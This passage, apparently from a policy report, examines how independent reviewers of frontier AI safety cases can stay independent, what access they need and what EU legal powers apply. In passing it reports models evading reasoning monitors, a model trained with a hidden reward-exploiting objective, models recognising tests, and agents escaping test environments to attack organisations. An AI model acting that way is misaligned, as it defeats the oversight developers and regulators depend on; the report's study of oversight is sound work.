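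Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they were still doing so as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

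A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

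METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once SecureBio finishes its current review. This caution towards a new partner is understandable, but it gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in the review that decides its promotion.

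OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What the company controls |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Whether the review comes out at all |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
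| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Transluce cannot publish |

Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise on unverified remarks, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only an employee could supply.

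In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes these terms, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase that also supports its commitments under September's White House accord on independent assessment.

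An evaluator's other business with a developer can compromise its review even when the contract lets it publish freely. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding any organisation with significant commercial ties to the developer (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

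Anthropic lists independence as one of four conditions for a good evaluator, along with expertise, access and freedom to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives taking no funding from the developer as an example of independence. Accenture does not meet that test. Goodfire raises a different concern, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but it would still be awkward for it to review a possible buyer.

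Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison omits that banks do not choose their examiners, who work for a regulator that can punish the banks. Even so, when the economist David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision in 2009, one employee told him of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

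### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator relies on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

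OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the company had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety group, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

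Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both sides may also be sincere, since an employer can see a leak where an employee sees part of the job. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI has continued to work with METR, but it acknowledges that METR's latest assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

Whatever happened, the remaining employees have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. A developer can reassure them by listing in advance what they may not share and allowing everything else. Anthropic's agreement with METR works roughly this way, with exceptions for customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. If a developer later dismisses an employee who dealt with the reviewers, it should explain why in writing to someone outside the company both sides trust.

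### Distance from ministers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. No Act of Parliament established the institute, so ministers can change its purpose or budget without new legislation. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In the same announcement, they presented a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

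AISI has published unwelcome findings about developers' safeguards despite these arrangements. Being inside government gives it access to secret intelligence and a direct route to the Prime Minister. But outsiders have little way of knowing whether ministers have ever discouraged a finding, and AISI would be badly placed to approve or refuse a release that its own department wanted.

CAISI, the American testing centre, has changed more. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release (FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025, under a new president, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the industry's main point of contact in government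 and took on the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

This is a milder form of the double role that the Atomic Energy Commission had. The centre kept testing after the change and found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent the following month. But the change shows how easily a government can redirect a body that was not established by law. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed formal authorisation for the centre among the measures safety advocates should seek from Congress.

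Ministers can also want a harsh verdict. The Commerce Department oversees both the centre and the bureau that restricted Fable 5, so a developer might worry that whatever it shows the testers will reach officials who can shut off its model. Independence from ministers protects developers as well as the public, so developers may be more willing to support it.

Legal protection can fail too. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed five-year terms, and the law lists the grounds on which a president may remove them. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. A fixed term makes interference more visible and more difficult, but it depends on courts and legislators to enforce it.

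### What distance costs

Making a reviewing body more independent can leave it with less expertise. The people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer, used to work there or hope to. A body that excludes all of them may miss faults that an insider would see at once. METR's close contact with Anthropic led to corrections that the DeepMind reviewers, working at a distance, had little chance of getting.

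Some kinds of distance between reviewers and developers have little value. A rule barring anyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the best critics, including people who left because they disagreed with their employer. If reviewers never meet the developer's staff, they may misread a document and raise objections that a short conversation would have settled.

This argument is strong against keeping reviewers physically and socially distant from the developer, but much weaker against keeping them financially and legally separate. METR's six employees can learn from Anthropic's staff every day without giving the company a veto. The Gujarat auditors did not become less skilled when a central pool paid them. A reviewing body should therefore let its people work close to the developer while keeping their pay, assignments and right to publish outside the developer's control.

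Working closely with the company still carries a risk, because people find it hard to criticise colleagues they like. The reviewing body can reduce this risk by bringing in someone who has never worked at the company to read each finding before publication.

### Comparing the remedies

An industry levy makes developers pay for review without letting them choose their reviewers. Britain's nuclear regulator already gets most of its income from charges on the companies it regulates. A levy protects reviewers only if the law sets the amount and developers must pay it whatever the reviewers find. There are so few frontier developers that one might supply a third of the budget, so the reviewing body also needs a reserve in case a developer leaves the country or fails. The Gujarat experiment did not directly test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for its central pool themselves.

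Assigning reviewers is better supported by evidence, but it requires enough reviewers to choose from. More than 30 audit firms were available in Gujarat each year, whereas only a handful of organisations can currently review a frontier safety case. The body may have to choose from a short list and let the developer object only to a specific conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. That would protect secrets, but it would also shorten the list and make each evaluator more dependent on one company.

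Fixed terms help leaders and reviewers in different ways. A leader with a secure term of five or six years can publish an unwelcome report without fear of losing the job, especially if the term cannot be renewed. Limiting reviewers to perhaps two years on one developer makes them less likely to grow too close to it, but wastes some of what they have learned. Overlapping terms would let the outgoing reviewer train the next.

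Cooling-off periods address the risk that an inspector is looking for a job with the company under inspection. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they were in charge of examining. AI companies pay so much that a similar rule could put good people off joining the reviewing body, unless it pays them during the wait. The rule should also prevent staff from reviewing a recent employer, and staff should sell any shares in developers before they start.

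Giving reviewers the right to publish is the easiest remedy and needs no new law. The contract should list the only grounds for redaction and set a deadline for the developer to propose redactions. When Anthropic let three research groups study conversations with its models, it limited its contractual right of review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Accuracy is the easiest of these grounds to abuse, because a company can call any unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. The developer should be able to point out errors and publish a reply, but the reviewer should decide what to change.

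The right to publish does not help when reviewers never look for a problem or decide to leave out a finding, so it works best alongside assigned reviewers and secure funding. The contract should also allow the body to disclose that a developer has withdrawn, when it did so and how far the review had got.

### The minimum for each role

How much independence a body needs depends on what it can do with its findings and on who else is checking them.

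| Role | Minimum distance from developers | Minimum distance from ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No fee or future work that depends on the findings, publication without consent, and disclosure of all ties | It can sit inside a ministry if it publishes its advice without clearance |
| Gatekeeping | Funding by levy or taxation, no say for developers in who reviews them, no shares, and a cooling-off period | Its own founding law, leaders on fixed terms, and no duty to promote the industry |
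| Challenge | The developer cannot choose or dismiss the challengers, reduce their pay or delete an objection | Ministers cannot close an objection or remove a challenger during a review |
| Advocacy | No money from, or other business with, the developer it argues against | A budget that neither the judge nor a minister can cut because of the arguments it makes |

An adviser needs the least independence, because someone else makes the decision and readers who know about the adviser's ties can allow for them. A gatekeeper needs the most, because its approval may be the last check before release, and both developers and ministers may want a particular answer. An advocate does not have to be neutral, but it must be free to make the strongest case for its side.

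By these standards, METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to the minimum for an adviser, although Anthropic can still end METR's access. Accenture's agreement falls short because it and Anthropic do other business together. AISI could serve as an adviser from within its ministry if it published more of its advice, but it would have to leave the ministry before becoming a gatekeeper.

A government that expects to turn an advisory body into a gatekeeper should hold it to the stricter independence standard from the beginning. By the time the body gets its new powers, its leaders will have been dealing with the same few developers for years, and those developers will have learned what to expect from it.

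## What reviewers need to see

An independent reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows it too little. Anthropic's private answers changed parts of METR's assessment, while the DeepMind reviewers could not tell whether the engineering records they wanted existed. A reviewing body should negotiate its access item by item, because "full access" could mean anything from an unredacted document to a copy of the model's weights.

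### Eight levels of access

The levels below run roughly from what developers share most readily to what they guard most closely. A body can have a later level without an earlier one. For example, an evaluator might test a model without its safeguards but never read the safety case.

| Level of access | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The public text | Whether the conclusion follows from the published claims |
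| The unredacted safety case | Whether the missing passages change the argument |
| Underlying data and test logs | Whether the results are accurate, and whether the developer left any out |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people followed the procedures, and which doubts they kept out of the document |
| The model through its normal interface | Whether the model behaves as the developer describes when an ordinary user tries it |
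| The model without safeguards, with its written reasoning visible | What the model could do if the safeguards failed, and whether it recognises tests |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or the weights | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities or removes refusals |
| Records of internal use and incidents | Whether the safeguards worked in practice, and how staff responded when they did not |

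Suppose the developer in the power-grid example has built a stronger model. The developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to help an amateur attack the grid, so it claims that its safeguards stop such misuse. The details that follow are invented.

In its public text, the developer reports that the safeguards blocked all 1,000 attacks in a test. A common rule of thumb is that a safeguard with no failures in n independent trials has a true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence, or about 0.3 per cent for 1,000 trials. But the reader has to trust the developer's description of the test, even in a long document such as Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers safeguards, monitoring after launch and independent outside testing.

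The unredacted safety case shows that the company switches off its monitoring software for 30 large business customers. The company had a good reason to withhold this, since attackers could target those accounts, but the safety claim covers fewer users than it appeared to in the redacted version.

The test logs show that the 1,000 attacks were variations on only 40 tricks. If the variations add no further evidence, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. At that rate, someone who tried 20 new tricks would have a 79 per cent chance of getting at least one past the safeguards, compared with 6 per cent at the original rate.

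In an interview, an engineer mentions that the company made the software less sensitive a week before launch because it was blocking too many harmless requests. All the logs predate that change. The reviewers can use the model's normal interface to try their own attacks on the new setting. If every attack fails, though, they can't tell whether the model refused, the software blocked the request or the model lacked the knowledge to help.

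Removing a model's safeguards lets reviewers tell whether it fails a task because it can't do it or because it refuses. AISI removed them for a test it published in December 2026, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A reviewer using a version that refused such requests could not have measured this ability.

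The result does not show that a member of the public could do the same. OpenAI answered that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. No security staff monitored the simulated network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A reviewer of the safeguards claim therefore needs the model without safeguards, to see how much depends on them, as well as the released version, to test whether they work.

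Fine-tuning would show whether a customer allowed to train the model further could remove its refusals, or how quickly a thief with the weights could do so. Finally, the incident records show that the software flagged a suspicious account and nobody looked at the alert for nine days. Such records cover only what the developer monitors. When METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, it recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all.

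Even with all eight levels, the reviewers cannot rule out an attack that nobody noticed. They can support the narrower claim that the safeguards, in their current setting, block the kinds of attack that the company and the reviewers have tried.

### Research on what limited access misses

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the early argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a reviewer can only send the model requests and read its answers. This can reveal bad behaviour but is a poor way to rule it out. They recommended white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documents and the developer's own test results. They drew mostly on existing technical research and did not compare auditors who had different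 levels of access.

Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only use the model through an interface and failed to find it.

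Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The training data also included documents that described the scoring errors, a clearer clue than reviewers can normally expect. The result still suggests that a competent team can miss a serious problem when it sees only the model's answers.

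A reviewer limited to ordinary requests might conclude that a model has lost dangerous knowledge when fine-tuning could restore it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Casper and colleagues tested methods for removing such knowledge and found that fine-tuning could undo the best of them within 16 steps. Testing a model by fine-tuning it matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. It also has some value for other models, because the success of these attacks helped predict whether new kinds of request would succeed.

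The DeepMind reviewers thought that tests alone could not justify a high-stakes release, and they argue that reviewers need more access as the stakes rise. They did not test Gemini with deeper access, so their review does not show what they would have found with it.

Seeing the model's written reasoning isn't always enough either. In preliminary tests by METR, Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes competently evade monitoring with their written reasoning switched off. METR therefore wanted Anthropic to fine-tune Opus 4.6 to find out how well it could hide harmful reasoning. Documents and interviews could not have provided this evidence, because nobody had run the experiment. Reviewers should have a way to request new tests as well as a right to see existing evidence.

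Reviewers can also see all the evidence and still miss the judgements behind it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI cautiously assumed that it could have done the task and scored the refusal as a success. OpenAI disclosed this but did not present it as a choice about which kind of error to prefer. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the bloc's rules on general-purpose AI, publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices. A reviewing body could start more simply by asking the developer to calculate important scores both ways.

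### METR's test for redactions

Developers will always withhold some of a safety case from the public, so somebody has to judge whether they withhold too much. METR did this for Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, using four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the company's public reasons
- Balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency
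- Materiality: whether METR's disagreements with the report depended on anything the company had removed

Anthropic had removed five passages, four of them for "intellectual property protection". METR accepted this label, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the company should have cited operational security too. METR considered all five redactions reasonable on balance, because publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

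However, the criteria do not cover the information Anthropic gave METR in private answers that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. Those answers mattered more than the redactions. For instance, METR withdrew one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become less likely to refuse to help with AI safety research, but the review does not include the explanation. A reviewing body should apply the same four criteria to everything it learns in private that changes its assessment.

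The reviewing body should also report any redactions to its own text. Anthropic's publication review led METR to reword its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR disclosed the change and said none of its main conclusions depended on the missing details.

### The dispute over British access

A reviewing body can lose access even when it has good relations with a developer. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. ITPro reported that Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September, was the first of the company's models that AISI did not test before release.

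AISI confirmed in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The reason remains unconfirmed. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* cites a Financial Times report in which a source said some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic declined to comment on that report, but had said earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

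On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico's two sources were anonymous, though one was a senior US official. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but a request from the White House does not prove that Anthropic had refused AISI anything new.

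The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its request. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) but received no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

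OpenAI has since confirmed that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but none of these statements shows that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it may not be how long AISI went without new models.

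Reviewers who depend on a foreign developer should get its written promise to tell them when it withholds a model and whether a government asked it to. They should be free to publish this information. Governments could also agree to share test results when they can't share the model. With such an agreement, AISI would have had American test results to work from in September, although it could not have checked them itself.

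### Theft, secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The most serious is the risk of weight theft, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's protections. But few reviews require reviewers to have their own copy of the weights. They can request fine-tuning through an interface, or work at the company on machines that prevent the weights from being copied elsewhere. The developer could then watch their tests and train later models to pass them, so the access agreement should forbid training on the tests and require that results be stored on a system the developer can't read.

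American patent cases offer a precedent for protecting trade secrets during review. An expert who needs to read a competitor's source code often does so in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only a limited number of pages. The same arrangement would suit test logs and unredacted safety cases. It would be less suitable for testing the model, because reviewers need their own software tools and enough computing power.

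Some information is dangerous to share, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Security clearances and a short list of named readers reduce the chance of a leak, but clearances can take months and exclude some good reviewers, particularly foreigners. A reviewing body should therefore start vetting people before the first case arrives, and require clearance only for material that could help an attacker, not for material that would merely embarrass the company.

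Reviews also take the time of employees whom the developer would rather have working on safety. METR's questions about Opus 4.6 sometimes led to several rounds of messages. Anthropic limited the burden by sharing its draft with a small group at METR, which could comment directly on the document and use a joint chat channel. METR received the first draft on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic its updated review on 4 March, so a review with close access need not be slow. If several bodies review the same model, the developer can give them the same standard set of evidence and keep meetings for new questions.

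Reviewers with secure access can still end up examining a different version of a system from the one in use. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff looked for flaws in its telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, while British officials, and later an oversight board, supervised it. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it examined matched the software in British networks.

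A developer may change a model after a reviewing body has completed its pre-release tests. The developer should therefore supply a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do, and a record of the safeguard settings, so that the reviewing body can check both against the released system. If either differs, the developer should explain the change and the reviewers should repeat the tests it affects.

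### How long access should last

Access that begins just before release comes too late for some risks. According to Inc. Russia (2026), AISI warned in its November letter to the Prime Minister that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before release and might never release some of them. It added that outsiders often can't check whether developers follow their own safety rules. A body concerned with sabotage or automated research should get access when wide internal use begins.

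Reviewers also need enough time to run the tests. In AISI's simulated network, GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours to succeed. A team with the model for one week could complete only three such runs in sequence. It could run more in parallel only if the developer provided enough computing power, so the agreement should guarantee that as well as a number of days.

Reviewers should keep their access after release for as long as the model is in use, because the developer may update it, loosen a safeguard or learn of an attack that nobody had tested. The developer should also keep each major version and its logs for several years after withdrawing it, so that investigators can reproduce a failure.

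### Hungary's proposal for teams inside laboratories

Hungary wants to make such access continuous. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, explains in 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that the team's members could work with developers during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary wants independent evaluators who already have security clearance. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough, and on 1 December he called on the EU to seek an international agreement (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

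A team on site could see internal use as it happens and ask about an incident while people still remember it. It would add less to the EU's formal rights than it might seem, because the AI Office can already demand documents and run its own tests. The European Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The main gain would be having a team in place before anyone had a reason to investigate.

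Getting a review team into the laboratories may be the hardest part. Most of the leading ones are in the United States, and if the reports about AISI are correct, the US government has already tried to delay an ally's testing. A developer might admit a team as a condition of selling its models in Europe, but it might also release its newest model elsewhere first.

Hungary's plan would also give the same team access to a project and the power to stop it. Employees may say less to someone who can halt their work, and experts who spend every day with a project may find it hard to stop that project. The EU could reduce both problems by letting the people on site gather evidence and having a separate group in Brussels decide how to act on it.

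### Minimum access for each role

The table assumes a model that could cause severe harm. The next section deals with the legal powers that would secure this access.

| Role | Minimum access | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The unredacted case, answers from staff, and the released version of the model. For advice on safeguards, also the model without them | From before the decision until the developer has replied |
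| Gatekeeping | All eight levels, with fine-tuning on the developer's machines instead of a copy of the weights | From the first stage that needs approval until the developer withdraws the model |
| Challenge | The unredacted case, test logs, staff, the internal team's objections, and a way to request new tests | Until every objection is closed or accepted, and again if new evidence reopens one |
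| Advocacy | Everything the judge sees about the system, plus the model with and without safeguards | Long enough to build and test a route to harm, and through any appeal |

A reviewing body that gets less access than this should limit its findings to what the evidence it has seen can support. An adviser who has seen only the public text of the safety case can report gaps in the argument, but should not give a verdict on whether the system is safe. A gatekeeper should treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse approval.

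## Which legal powers each role needs

A developer that gives reviewers access by agreement can also withdraw it. Legal powers let a reviewing body insist on seeing the evidence and, if necessary, on changes to the system. The eight main powers, roughly from mildest to most drastic, are to demand information, enter and test, order independent verification, require an answer or a fix, publish, attach conditions, stop work, and impose fines.

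The developer in the earlier example claims its safeguards would stop an amateur from using its model to attack a power grid. Its test used only 40 tricks, 30 business customers had no monitoring, and it made its monitoring software less sensitive a week before launch.

### Getting the evidence

A power to demand information would get reviewers the test logs, which would show if the developer tried only a few techniques. Officials can misuse this power to seek trade secrets or overwhelm a small company with questions. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act limits the power by requiring the European Commission to tell the developer the legal basis and purpose of each request, what information it wants, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The Commission can ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act, or for what its panel of independent scientists needs for its work.

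Reviewers also have to know what to ask for. They wouldn't request records of the change to the monitoring software unless they had heard about it. The law should therefore also require developers to report serious incidents without being asked, and protect employees who talk to the regulator.

The power to test a model lets reviewers try their own attacks. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when investigating a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of representatives from EU countries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including the weights, the source code and the machines that run the model. The Commission can also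 make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to train later models to pass the same tests.

Access this deep creates a risk of theft, but testing on the developer's machines reduces it. Officials could also use surprise visits to intimidate staff, so they should need a court order to enter the developer's offices without warning, unless they have reason to fear imminent harm.

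A reviewing body with few experts can instead order independent verification at the developer's expense. British financial regulators can already make a bank pay for a report by a "skilled person" and can choose that person themselves. In the power-grid example, an outside team could repeat the test with hundreds of new tricks. But consultants profit from long investigations, and a regulator that relies on them may never learn to judge the results. The regulator should therefore define the question, cap the cost and write its own conclusion.

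The EU has rules on who may test models for the Commission. The Commission must consider shared owners and staff when judging whether experts are independent, as well as any contracts with AI companies over at least the past 12 months. It doesn't have to reject an expert with such ties. A developer can object with reasons, and the Commission can dismiss an expert if there is serious doubt about their independence.

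### Changing what the developer does

A power to require a written answer would let the reviewers make the developer explain why 30 customers have no monitoring. A power to require a fix goes further, but a reviewing body that prescribes the fix is helping to design the system and will share the blame if it fails. It should name the fault, set a deadline and leave the solution to the developer. Britain's workplace safety inspectors do much the same with improvement notices, which identify a breach of the law and give the employer at least 21 days to fix it.

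Publishing the finding lets customers, insurers and other researchers act on it. It can also harm a company before anyone has heard its side, or reveal a working method to attackers. The developer should therefore see the text before publication and be able to request redactions on the same limited grounds as under a contract. Someone other than the reviewers should settle any disputes.

A reviewing body that can set conditions can make a release acceptable without blocking it. For example, it might let a developer sell a model only if the developer monitors every customer. Officials could abuse this power by making demands unrelated to safety, such as cheaper access for local companies, or by setting so many conditions that they amount to a refusal. For each condition, they should therefore state the risk it reduces and an expiry date.

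### Stopping work and imposing fines

A power to delay or suspend gives time to find out whether a doubt is justified. It is most valuable before an irreversible step. A pause in training is easier to reverse, because developers can usually resume from the latest saved copy of the model. The power can do great damage if officials use it to favour a competitor or settle a political quarrel. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 showed that a developer can do little when nobody has published the standard it must meet.

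The law should state what level of danger justifies a stop order. The first order should last only a short time, include written reasons, and lapse unless different officials confirm it. The EU has a strong version of this power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under its procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the rules, don't mention this power. The first developer to receive such an order might well ask a court whether the Act authorises it.

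Fines make the other powers harder to ignore. They deter a company only if

p·F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator discovers the violation, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a test lets a developer launch a month early and earn an extra $100 million, and that the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of finding out. The fine must then exceed $500 million.

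Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In this example, that would be enough to deter a company with turnover above about $17 billion. California's limit of $1 million per violation would not be enough, though lawsuits and lost customers might add to the deterrent.

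Heavy fines can also discourage a developer from admitting a mistake. A regulator can reduce this effect by fining less when the developer reports a problem promptly and more when it hides one. The AI Act limits these fines to intentional or negligent conduct and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase them.

### How Brussels has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first two sets of formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. One set covered safety and security, including the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than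 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In the autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission a complete picture, and it had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator that demands documents cannot obtain records the developer never made, so a law that relies on incident reports also has to require monitoring.

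*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some believe it applies only to models on the market, while the agents belonged to models in testing. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission gains its powers only after containment has failed, but a body that reviews safety cases for training or internal use needs those powers earlier.

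The Commission has made little use of its stronger powers. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Civil society groups want EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

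### Which laws require something like a safety case

The closest equivalent to a safety case is the model report in the EU's code of practice, which contains much of the same material. A developer that signs the code must explain in the report why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta declined when it came out in 2025.

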